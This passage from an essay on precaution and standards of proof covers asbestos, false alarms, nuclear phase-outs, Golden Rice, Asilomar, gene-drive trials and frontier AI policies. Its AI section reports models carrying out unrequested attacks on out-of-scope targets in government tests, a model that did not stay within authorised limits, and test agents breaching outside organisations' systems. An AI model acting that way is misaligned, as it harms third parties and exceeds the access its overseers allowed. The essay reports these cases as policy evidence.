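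Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, which helped to keep people confident. By the time doctors could count the victims of one decade's dust, the factories were cleaner, so managers could always blame the deaths on past conditions. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Visitors to British asbestos plants in the 1980s also heard about the healthy old men who came to the annual pensioners' party, but this evidence left out the workers who had died of asbestosis.

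The famous asbestos case only partly supports strict precaution. From 1898 to 1930 officials had grounds for suspicion, and a precautionary rule would have made a difference. By 1965 they had good evidence of lethal harm, and an official who compared expected deaths would have restricted asbestos severely. So the 34,000 Dutch victims resulted mostly from ignoring what was already known. The earlier failure was that nobody traced the nine dead workers, though a clerk could have done so in a few days.

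### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A collection of disasters can't show how often precaution is a mistake. When the European Environment Agency's editors prepared the first volume, they invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched for such cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

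Hansen and Tickner give a fuller account of the search in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, from the agency's second volume. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", followed up references and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them in a few works by critics of regulation. They accepted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later science showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk didn't exist.

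| Verdict | Cases | An example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

In two of the four genuine false alarms, the US government took action rather than holding back. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return and do as much damage as the year before. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Health workers had vaccinated about 40 million people when reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve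 disease. By mid-December there had been 107 reported cases of the syndrome and six deaths. The flu epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger, but the official minutes record no real discussion of his idea.

The other two cases concerned food. American regulators required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder cancer in rats, though scientists later concluded that the mechanism doesn't operate in people. For years they also held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria.

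Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with neglected warnings. They count four among 88 cases, or about 5%, but another 32 cases, including genetically modified organisms, are still disputed. If all 32 proved harmless, there could be as many as 36 false alarms, or 41%. The count also can't be compared with the agency's own cases, because the agency's editors chose the 14 in the first volume to illustrate neglected warnings.

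Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes the attempt to count but objects that the review labels many uncertain risks as "real" although nobody has demonstrated any harm. For example, he says it treats deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements, and statistical associations as known causes. If he is right, some of the 28 belong among the disputed cases. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that anyone could try.

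Even sorting every case correctly would not settle the ministry's question. This review defines a false alarm as a risk that didn't exist, but restraint can be a mistake even when the risk is real. Nuclear power, for example, carries a real risk, so closing a reactor isn't a false alarm, but the closure may still kill more people than it saves.

Counting only cases where a regulator acted also leaves out harm from fear alone. After a 1998 paper on 12 children suggested a link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Technologies banned early are hard to classify because nobody gathers the years of experience that could establish their safety, and the evidence stays in dispute.

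### Deaths from closing reactors

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Japan then stopped its other nuclear reactors, and Germany decided to close all of its reactors. Economists have since estimated how many people died because of these decisions.

Japanese power companies replaced the lost electricity by burning imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose, by as much as 38% in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) used these regional differences in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* to estimate how higher electricity prices affected deaths. They found that people used less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather. In the 2019 working paper, they estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28%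 of the population. If the rest of the country was affected in the same way, the national figure would be about 4,600.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a summary by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi for the libertarian Cato Institute, attributes 1,232 deaths to the evacuation after the Fukushima nuclear accident and projects 130 from radiation. They conclude that stopping nuclear production has contributed to more deaths than the accident.

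The shutdown has to be judged by the accidents it might have prevented, so that comparison doesn't settle whether it was a mistake. Closing the other reactors couldn't save anyone from an accident that had already happened. If each future accident would have killed about 1,360 people, the shutdown would have had to avert more than three of them in four years to prevent as many deaths as it caused. Japan had suffered one such accident in more than 40 years of nuclear power, so the shutdown still looks like a mistake, though this leaves out the loss of homes and farmland.

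The evacuation was itself a precaution. If some of the 1,232 people who died because of it would have been safer at home, their deaths should be counted as harm caused by precaution, which strengthens the case against the frightened response.

A later study by Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka also supports the idea that saving electricity can be deadly. They found that more people died on very hot days in regions where the government had asked for larger cuts in electricity use, because residents ran their air conditioning less. The study doesn't verify the number of deaths from cold.

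Germany's closures had a less direct effect. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors at once and two more by 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a computer model on hourly records of prices, weather, fuel costs and electricity demand to predict how much each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The economists put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution.

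The best-known figure from this work, in the Washington Examiner's headline *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, comes from that first version. That version valued the deaths at $8.7 billion, or about $7.9 million each. The final version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), covers data up to 2019, according to emLab's *Out of phase*, and lowers the team's cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. The lower cost may reflect fewer deaths, a lower value for each death, or both, so it is safer to describe the 1,100 as the earlier estimate.

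The conclusion still holds after the revision. Suppose a major accident at a German reactor would cost €300 billion, a figure invented for illustration. At the low estimate of €3 billion a year, closing the ten reactors was worthwhile only if it removed at least a 1% yearly chance of such an accident. By 2011 the world's power reactors had operated for roughly 14,000 reactor-years and had two accidents of the worst class, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 7,000 reactor-years, or a yearly chance of one in 700 for ten reactors. On those numbers, the closures avoided an expected loss of about €430 million a year and cost at least seven times as much. Two accidents are little evidence, but the true risk would have to be far higher than they suggest to change the conclusion.

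Much of the harm depended on what replaced the reactors. If Germany had closed coal plants first and kept the reactors until it had built enough wind and solar power, the phase-out would have killed far fewer people. Jarvis and colleagues assume that Germany's supply of renewable electricity would have grown just as much without the phase-out. If the phase-out encouraged some of that growth, they have left out one of its benefits.

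In a 2015 survey, more than 81% of German residents supported the country's nuclear phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people overestimate how likely and how deadly a nuclear accident would be, and that air pollution is less noticeable. Air pollution kills people through heart attacks and lung diseases that also have other causes, so doctors cannot attribute any particular death to a reactor's closure.

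### The delay of Golden Rice

Golden Rice supplies beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds and kills young children in poor countries. Researchers announced a first version of the rice in 2000. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

In the best-known estimate, Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that the delay in India had led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years over roughly a decade. If each child who died lost 60 years of life, that would be about 23,000 deaths, or fewer if part of the total reflects illness and blindness.

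This estimate is much less firm than those for the reactors. Economists could observe what happened when Japan and Germany lost their nuclear power, but nobody has observed millions of Indian children eating Golden Rice. The figure depends on how many farmers would have grown it, how many families would have eaten it, and how many children would otherwise have gone without vitamin A, given that other programmes already supplied some children with capsules.

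The harm caused by opponents and regulators of golden rice also depends on when the rice would have been ready. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which was breeding the crop in the Philippines, reported that its test variety yielded less than comparable local rice. If no variety fit for farmers could have existed before 2012, opponents and regulators caused little of the loss that Wesseler and Zilberman attribute to them. Supporters answer that strict rules also slowed the breeding. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. The delay probably caused deaths, but no one can responsibly say how many.

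### What the record leaves out

All of these cases involve harms that people survived, so they are little help in estimating the chance of a harm nobody survives. Most of the harms were also confined to one place or grew as use grew. More asbestos meant more disease, and when a country stopped using it, fewer people inhaled it, although old buildings remained dangerous and people already exposed went on dying for decades. A society could therefore discover its mistake with asbestos and at least stop adding to the harm, but it might never have that chance with a mirror-image bacterium.

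Successful precautions are also missing because they look like false alarms. If a government prevents a disaster, people see an expensive programme and no disaster, just as they would if there had never been any danger. The 88 alleged false alarms include the destruction of the ozone layer, which critics listed in 1994, after governments had agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. If people judge precautions by whether a disaster followed, more effective measures will seem more foolish.

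Investigators can sometimes check whether a precaution was needed by looking at places that didn't take it. In 1976 about 160 million Americans remained unvaccinated against swine flu, and it didn't appear anywhere in the world that winter, so the vaccine can't explain its absence. The risk of reducing nitrites could also be checked, because manufacturers cut the residues in cured meat to a fifth without losing the protection against botulism. But if every country refuses to build a mirror-image bacterium, there will be no country that built one to compare with the rest, so no later event will prove that the restraint is wise, even if it is.

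### Two bad arguments from history

Earlier false alarms are some reason to doubt a new one when the cases are alike. If 50 food additives of one chemical type have caused alarm and all proved harmless, an official has good reason to be calmer about the fifty-first. But saccharin is no guide to a gene drive, which works by a different mechanism, spreads, and can't be withdrawn once released. People who dislike a new restriction often say that because earlier panics were unfounded, this one must be too, and a favourite example is biologists' fears about recombinant DNA in the 1970s.

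Even if most past warnings were false, that may not be enough to justify dismissing a new one. Suppose 95% of warnings about grave harm from new technologies have been wrong, and an official knows nothing else about the present one. She should put the chance that it is right at 5%. In the earlier example, a gene drive would save 29,000 people over ten years but might kill a million, so releasing it was worthwhile only if the chance of that harm was below about 2.8%. She would therefore have to refuse. A better estimate, based on the mosquito's actual place in its food chain, could easily bring the chance below that limit, and then she should release it.

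For human extinction the argument fails altogether, because only survivors can look back on the warnings.

Opponents of a technology make the reverse mistake when they argue that earlier warnings were ignored and proved right, so the present one is right too. The European Environment Agency's cases can't support this argument, because its editors chose them for warnings that proved right, and such cases don't show how many ignored warnings proved wrong. Suppose that officials ignored 34 warnings that proved right. If they also ignored six that proved wrong, 85% of the ignored warnings were right, but if they ignored 966 that proved wrong, the share is 3.4%.

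Deane's warning deserved attention because of her evidence, injured workers and a microscope slide, which did not depend on how officials responded. The 1998 paper that warned about a vaccine was also based on a small number of patients. Large studies then found no link to autism, and by 2004 ten of the paper's authors had withdrawn their support for its findings. At first, an official could not have been sure which warning was right. The difference was that researchers checked the vaccine claim within a few years, while nobody carried out a proper health study of asbestos workers for 32 years.

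### Lessons for harm that cannot be undone

The most useful lesson from asbestos is to investigate early warnings promptly, including those from people without scientific standing. This applies to a self-sustaining gene drive too, but the investigation has to come before the release. If a field biologist in Uganda reports that a fish or a bat depends heavily on the target mosquito, sending someone to check would cost little, and what they found would be more useful than any finding made after the release.

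The latency lacuna matters even more for such a technology. A gene drive might spread for ten years without visible damage because the damage takes fifteen years to appear. A government that extended the releases because of those ten years would repeat Murray's mistake of 1906. It should first ask how long the feared harm would take to appear, and should not treat a shorter period without visible damage as evidence about that harm.

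A ministry can learn from the reactors to ask what people will do instead if it says no. If Uganda refused the gene drive, people would go on using bed nets, insecticides and medicines, and the ministry would need to estimate how well these would work and what harm they do. The same question applies to a ban on a chemical or an AI model, because users may turn to something worse.

Hansen and Tickner also advise taking particular care with any measure introduced on a large scale, because that is when an unforeseen effect becomes severe. This advice applies to precautions as well as inventions. A side effect that affects one person in 100,000 might not appear in a trial of 10,000, but it would affect 400 people among 40 million. But starting small does not guarantee a small effect with a gene drive that spreads by itself.

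Governments could eventually correct their mistake about asbestos because it was still possible to ban it, so the case doesn't show that regulation will catch up with a technology whose harm cannot be undone. Hansen and Tickner suggest that over-regulation may be short-lived because it "can be quickly caught", but irradiation took many years to be approved, and Golden Rice is still not approved in most of the countries that might use it.

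## Setting the standard of proof and releasing in stages

The ministry eventually has to tell Target Malaria what evidence it wants to see. Nobody can show that anything is perfectly safe, so the ministry has to say how much danger it would accept. It also has to say what Target Malaria may do while the evidence is still coming in.

### Proof up to a threshold

Whoever bears the burden of proof has to meet some threshold of evidence, developers for the claim that a technology is safe or opponents for the claim that it is dangerous. Critics of precaution often say that developers would have to prove absolute safety, which would stop all progress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misconception. Some advocates of precaution invited it, as when the Wingspread organisers wanted developers to vouch for harmlessness.

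Vaccine approval is an example of a threshold for releasing a technology. Millar and Heppner (2023) recall in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* that even in the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, nobody wanted to release vaccines first and test their safety afterwards. But the tests did not prove that the vaccines were completely safe. About 22,000 people received the vaccine in Pfizer's main trial. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of them suffered could still affect about one person in 7,000. Regulators accepted that risk because the disease was a much greater danger to most adults.

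On the earlier figures for Uganda, releasing the gene drive is worthwhile if the chance of the worst case is below about 2.8%, which could serve as the ministry's threshold. For an ordinary product, about 107 independent trials without harm would show with 95% confidence that the risk is below that level. A self-sustaining drive can't be tested this way because the first release may be irreversible. The evidence has to come from studies of how the drive, the mosquito and its food chain work.

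A regulator's standard of proof determines which mistakes it makes. Suppose 10 of 100 technologies submitted for approval are dangerous. A strict test stops nine of the dangerous ones, along with 30 of the 90 safe ones. A lenient test stops only five of the dangerous ones and five of the safe ones. The strict test therefore stops four more dangerous technologies but also 25 more safe ones. It is the better test if releasing a dangerous technology does more than about six times as much harm as blocking a safe one, which is probably true of a mirror-image bacterium but may not be true of a kitchen gadget. Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that how much evidence is enough depends partly on a value judgement about how bad each kind of error would be.

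### Who gathers the evidence

The burden of proof also affects whether anyone gathers the evidence. Suppose a safety study costs $10 million and a company expects to earn $200 million from its product. If the company may sell the product until someone proves it dangerous, the study can only lose it money, so it has a reason not to do it. If it can't sell the product without the study, it has a reason to spend the $10 million. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this argument to Alessandra Arcuri, who writes on law and economics.

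The incentive fails when the benefit goes to people other than the developer. If a product would be worth $100 million to the public but earn its maker only $5 million, no maker will pay $10 million to test it, so a rule meant to encourage testing yields no evidence. Target Malaria is a non-profit with nothing to sell, so it depends on donors for every study the ministry demands. A government that sets a high standard for such a technology should be ready to pay for some of the testing, or accept that the standard is in effect a ban.

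A company that pays for its own study also has reasons to design one it will pass. A regulator can limit this by fixing the design in advance and requiring the company to report every study it starts, including those it abandons.

Arcuri prefers to divide the burden of proof. Opponents who want a restriction should offer at least some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the developer should have to supply certain information before approval. Like the German rule, this would stop anyone from blocking a gene drive without evidence, and Target Malaria could not answer a serious ecological question just by demanding proof.

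The burden of proof decides the outcome when the evidence is poor, as it usually is for a technology that nobody has released, but hardly matters when the evidence is good enough for both sides to see the answer. For a self-sustaining gene drive, the choice between "safe until proven dangerous" and "dangerous until proven safe" might decide whether it is released, unless the ministry finds a way to gather more evidence first.

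### Two schemes for writing the rule

Randall's *Risk and Precaution* starts from the fact that a society has only one chance to study a new substance, species or technology before releasing it, and to test it if it can be confined securely. After release, people can only watch for damage and react early. The United States missed its chance with PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, and has since spent more than $50 billion cleaning up contaminated sites.

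Randall's rule has three parts that a regulator can adjust. If there is evidence stronger than *E* of a threat more serious than *T*, the regulator should apply a remedy stronger than *R*. The threat combines the size of the harm with its likelihood. *Threat and evidence* (2012), a chapter of his book, reserves the rule for a non-trivial chance of extraordinarily great harm, and describes as "obviously foolish" a principle that unfounded panic can trigger. In another chapter, *Remedy* (2011), Randall complains that critics attack a caricature in which the remedy is always a ban. Precautionary remedies may differ from ordinary ones only in coming earlier or including a wider margin of safety.

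In this scheme, a remedy should both protect people and produce more evidence. The more likely a remedy is to produce evidence, the less evidence the regulator needs to apply it, and the smaller the threat can be. For example, she can order a six-month study based on one credible report, but she needs much more to justify a permanent ban, because under a ban she may never find out whether she was right.

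Steel's rule has blanks for the harm, the knowledge and the precaution, which are filled in a set order. The regulator first chooses a safety target, and any failure to meet it counts as the harm. She then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that keeps the rule from forbidding the precaution it recommends, a requirement Steel calls consistency. If several precautions pass, she takes the cheapest, which he calls efficiency. These two requirements make up his account of proportionality.

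The table applies both schemes to a self-sustaining gene drive and to a hosted AI model that is good at hacking but that its developer can switch off. The targets are invented for the example.

| | Hosted AI model | Self-sustaining gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| Randall's evidence (*E*) | Testers obtain working attacks from the model | Cage trials confirm the spread, and an ecologist has a credible account of how it would do harm |
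| Randall's threat (*T*) | Costly break-ins, which the developer can reduce by withdrawing the model | Lasting damage in several countries, even at a chance of 1 in 100 |
| Randall's remedy (*R*) | Access for a few vetted users, monitoring and a rehearsed shutdown | No field release during ecological studies and work on a way to stop the drive |
| Steel's safety target | The developer can stop any misuse within a day | Less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of deaths that no later government could stop |
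| Steel's knowledge condition | A demonstration by testers | A known mechanism that studies have not yet ruled out |
| Steel's precaution | Restrict the hacking functions and leave the rest available | Postpone the release and fix a date for reconsidering it |

The AI precaution could defeat its own purpose if it kept the model from people who repair software while attackers used a rival model. Giving the repairers access first avoids this. Postponing the drive passes the consistency test if all the harm it causes stops when the government changes its mind, but it may not. If a drug-resistant form of malaria could take hold during the delay and persist, there would be a known way for the postponement to cause deaths that no later government could stop, and the rule would forbid postponing too. The ministry would then have to demand stronger evidence on both sides and start again.

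Ecological studies finished before the gene drive is ready cost money, but no one dies waiting for them. Under Steel's efficiency rule, they are preferable to a ban as long as they would meet the same target.

Neil Manson's review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises two worries about putting this into practice. One is that Steel builds precaution into the science, the choice of rule and the rule itself, so the same harm may count two or three times. Toxicologists, for example, often take the dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it by 100 to get a limit for people. If a regulator then divides by 10 out of caution, and a minister does the same, the limit ends up 10,000 times below the animal dose, although nobody has learned anything since the toxicologist finished. The remedy is for each person to record the margin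 they add, so that the next person can see it.

Manson also worries that the harm conditions use words like "catastrophic" and "irreversible" without defining them. He thinks Steel in effect takes irreversible damage to mean damage that takes a long time to repair, and asks how long is too long. A ministry can decide this for a particular case, even though no general theory will settle it for every case. It could say, for instance, that it will treat a harm as irreversible if the toll would still be rising ten years after the last release.

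### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Biologists set a standard of this kind for themselves in the 1970s. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned him in 1971 to object that the bacteria might escape, settle in people and carry the tumour genes with them.

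By 1974 joining DNA from different species had become easy enough for many laboratories to do. In July of that year Berg and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off from experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and from experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The halt was voluntary, and as far as anyone knows scientists respected it.

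In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to lift the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They had hardly any data on the danger. They agreed to let most of the work resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The lowest-risk experiments needed only ordinary good laboratory practice, while the riskiest needed airlocks, lower air pressure inside than outside, and protective clothing. The participants still wanted a few experiments deferred, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous germs.

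Containing the organism biologically as well as behind walls made this workable. *Resilience* (Marchant and Stevens, 2017) describes how many early experiments used a disabled strain of *E. coli* that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health later required that no more than about one cell in 100 million of such a strain survive in ordinary conditions. At that limit, a spill of a billion bacteria would leave about ten alive, but ten litres of dense culture can hold ten trillion, which would leave about 100,000. This helps explain why participants at the Asilomar meeting also wanted to defer some experiments with more than ten litres.

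The National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within three years. By then, specialists in infectious disease had concluded that the laboratory strain was very unlikely to become able to cause an epidemic, and government scientists had found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious in mice than the virus itself. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

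People still disagree about what this proves. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter. In 1999, he called the episode painful and advised scientists never to postpone experiments with clear benefits "for fear of dangers that can't be quantified" (quoted in Marchant and Stevens). Berg, writing in *Nature* in 2008, considered the meeting a success because it allowed the research to go ahead and earned the public's trust.

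Watson was right that the feared harms didn't appear. But his rule would have allowed the experiments however great the danger, as long as nobody could quantify it, and a danger is hardest to quantify before anyone has studied it. The halt itself also did little damage to research. It lasted about seven months, and the guidelines took another sixteen. Some work on cancer viruses waited longer, and nobody has a good estimate of what was lost as a result.

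Later evidence suggests there was probably no disaster for the Asilomar precautions to prevent, so Berg's side would claim too much by saying they prevented one. The better argument for the precautions is that nobody knew this in 1975, and that they still let people find out. They worked for an organism that scientists could weaken, contain in a laboratory and study in mice. But a gene-drive mosquito too weak to survive outside the laboratory would be useless for controlling malaria.

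### Testing gene drives in phases

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine took up that problem in *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016). The committee found too little evidence to support releasing any gene-drive organism at that time. It did not recommend a blanket moratorium, though, because it thought the possible benefits justified laboratory work and highly controlled field trials. It recommended phases, adapted from guidance for other modified mosquitoes:

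- **Phase 0:** preparing the research.
- **Phase 1:** laboratory studies, including cages.
- **Phase 2:** field trials under close control.
- **Phase 3:** staged release into the environment.
- **Phase 4:** surveillance after release.

Developers move to the next phase only if the results so far support it, and they may have to go back. The OECD similarly advises scaling up new technologies in general gradually and continuing to update the rules as people learn more.

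Risk rises a little with each phase of testing for most products, but for a self-sustaining gene drive nearly all of it arrives between phase 1, in cages, and phase 2, in the field. A cage can be sealed and its mosquitoes killed, whereas a field trial may already be the release. A trial with a 10% chance of letting the drive spread carries that risk even if it is labelled phase 2.

Researchers can start with smaller steps. In 2019 Target Malaria released about 6,400 sterile modified males, without a gene drive, in the village of Bana in Burkina Faso, to learn how such insects behave in the wild and how to run a release. Designs whose spread fades after some generations could come next, perhaps on a remote island. Several safeguards are also better than one. Marchant and Stevens quote a group of gene-drive researchers who disagreed about which precautions to take but agreed that "any single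 confinement strategy could fail". If an African mosquito got past the doors of a laboratory in London, it would find neither the warmth nor the mates it needs in the English winter. A laboratory in Uganda lacks that second safeguard, which is a reason to test the more dangerous designs in London first.

None of these steps shows what a self-sustaining drive would do across a continent, but they can show that something is wrong. A ministry that uses them should say beforehand which results would make it stop. It might stop if caged mosquitoes developed resistance within ten generations, or if a predator near Bana got more than a fifth of its food from the target species. Without such limits, completing each phase looks like a reason to start the next.

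### Thresholds for frontier AI

The leading AI companies also use staged standards, but they write most of the standards themselves. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. An ability is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with a High ability, and if the ability is Critical, it must also have them during development.

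OpenAI first treated a newly launched model as High for hacking in February 2026, according to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. *Path to Astra* reports that the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level on 1 September. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

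That is roughly the table's remedy for a hosted model, and it is reasonable for a technology that can be recalled, but it depends on the refusals holding. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's filters switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model carried out an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task. An earlier OpenAI model had done so in 6.3%. The attacks were simulated and users don't get the model without its filters, so the figure isn't the chance of an attack by the released product, but it does show how much that product's safety depends on the filters.

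OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company that never held anything back would have a standard in name only. But outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether the company would have made the same decision if a rival had been about to overtake it.

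In its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

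There is a serious argument for the change. If one careful company stops and three careless ones continue, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence over the others. But the change makes the standard depend on who is ahead. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The size of its developer's lead affects how much good a pause would do, but does not change the chance of catastrophe. A company may still have a sound reason to release the model, but customers and governments should not take the release as a sign that it met a safety standard.

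A standard of proof may have to apply before testing starts as well as before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (METR, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

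Carmakers had met the same problem. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car being tested in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. Millar and Heppner report that Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it could test its own software. They want developers who test in public to leave existing safeguards on, get informed consent from the people they expose, and report harm when it happens. It is hard to get consent from every pedestrian in Arizona and impossible to get it from everyone whose computer an AI agent might reach. For hacking tests, the useful demand is to leave safeguards on. That would mean using a network that has no working route to the outside and that somebody other than the test team has tried to escape from.

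### Laws that ask for evidence before release

Randall (2011), in *A role for precaution in an integrated risk management framework*, notes that the United States regulates new drugs and pesticides with precaution, although it has made no general commitment to precaution. Unlike the drug rules, few AI laws require a regulator's approval before release.

| Measure | What developers have to do | Evidence before release? |
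|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Assess the system against set requirements | Yes, but not until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general models | Evaluate and reduce serious risks, keep records, report incidents | Yes, but no regulator has to approve the release |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Pass a security assessment and register services that could sway public opinion | Yes, mainly about content |
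| California's frontier AI law of 2025 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report incidents | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents | Disclosure |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Keep internal controls and hire an outside auditor | Audit, and voluntary |

The later European dates come from an amending law that took effect in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Britain has no law for the most capable models, and the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no bill.

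If a company has to publish its thresholds, outsiders can notice when it changes them, which is how Anthropic's rewriting of its policy became news. An audit can show whether a company follows its own rules. But neither disclosure nor an audit shows that the rules are strict enough. A company whose rules allowed it to release any model with less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would pass an audit as long as it followed them.

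This may be tolerable for a hosted model, but California's law doesn't require a developer to get approval before publishing a model's weights either. If irreversibility is the reason for a stricter test, a law that treats hosted models and published weights alike is probably too strict on hosted models or too lenient on published weights.

### Resilience instead of prediction

Marchant and Stevens think that regulators expect too much from tests before release. For many new technologies, they argue, nobody can list the dangers in advance, so both risk analysis and precaution end up as arguments about guesses. They would put more effort into resilience, which means noticing harm early, limiting it and recovering from it. Wildavsky made the general case for resilience in 1988, and Marchant and Stevens turn it into a list of legal tools.

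Some of these tools are procedures, such as monitoring after release, compulsory reviews and sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless someone renews it. Others are preparations, such as stockpiled medicines, backup systems, compensation funds and kill switches that disable a product. A sunset clause is particularly good protection against mistaken restraint, because officials who want to keep a ban have to act to renew it.

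Reviews can loosen rules as well as tighten them. In 1990 California ordered large carmakers to make 2% of their sales emission-free by 1998 and 10% by 2003, and promised to review the programme every two years. It later relaxed the targets. Marchant and Stevens count this as a success, because the original targets might not have been achievable. Someone who wanted cleaner air could say the regulator gave in to carmakers.

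Marchant and Stevens accept that the case for acting beforehand is much stronger if the harm is serious and irreversible. For example, they would apply strict precaution to research that makes flu viruses more contagious, and perhaps not allow it at all.

Their own evidence shows further limits. Major American regulations often take six to eight years to write. A harm that doubles every year grows 128-fold in seven years, so a government that plans to respond quickly needs emergency powers ready in advance. Confidence can also prevent preparation. Japan's nuclear industry, they report, apparently had no robots that could enter a highly radioactive plant, because owning them would have suggested that an accident was possible. The most important kill switches for living things are "suicide genes", which destroy an organism after it escapes, but by 2017 these had not been shown to work outside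 the laboratory.

Marchant and Stevens also chose artificial intelligence as their example of a technology best handled through resilience, because they considered its gravest risks "diffuse and distant". That description was fair in 2017 but is less convincing after the Hugging Face incident, in which an evaluation caused harm before any customer had the model. Resilience can still work for a hosted model, as the recall of Fable 5 showed.

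A ministry could still use resilience to lower its standard of proof, provided that the response works. It can accept more doubt about a gene drive's effects if the developer has shown in the field that he can stop the drive within two seasons, but it should not do so if he only has a plan to invent a method when he needs one.

### Signs of a bad standard

Confident people and frightened people both write standards that look strict on paper. Some signs that overconfidence set the standard are:

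- The developer raises the threshold when a product reaches it, without new evidence that the product is safer than people thought.
- The release date is fixed before the test results are in.
- The people who will profit from a pass design the test, run it and mark it.
- The plan relies on a recall that nobody has ever tried.

Fear has its own signs:

- Opponents can't name any result that would satisfy them.
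- Each answered question leads to a new one, and nobody ever drops an old one.
- The same proof is necessary for a product that fades within a season as for one that spreads by itself.
- The rules forbid the experiments that would supply the missing evidence.
- Nobody has estimated what refusal will cost.

A single sign proves little, because people may change a standard of proof in response to evidence or for other reasons. The National Institutes of Health repeatedly lowered its requirements for recombinant DNA, and was right to, because experiments had shown that the danger was smaller than people had feared. Anthropic weakened its pledge because of what its competitors might do, which is not evidence of how dangerous its own models are. An ecologist who raises a new objection after a cage trial may be responding to something the trial revealed. To tell these cases apart, the ministry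 needs a dated record of the standard and the reason for each change.

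## Deciding who may release and when restraint ends

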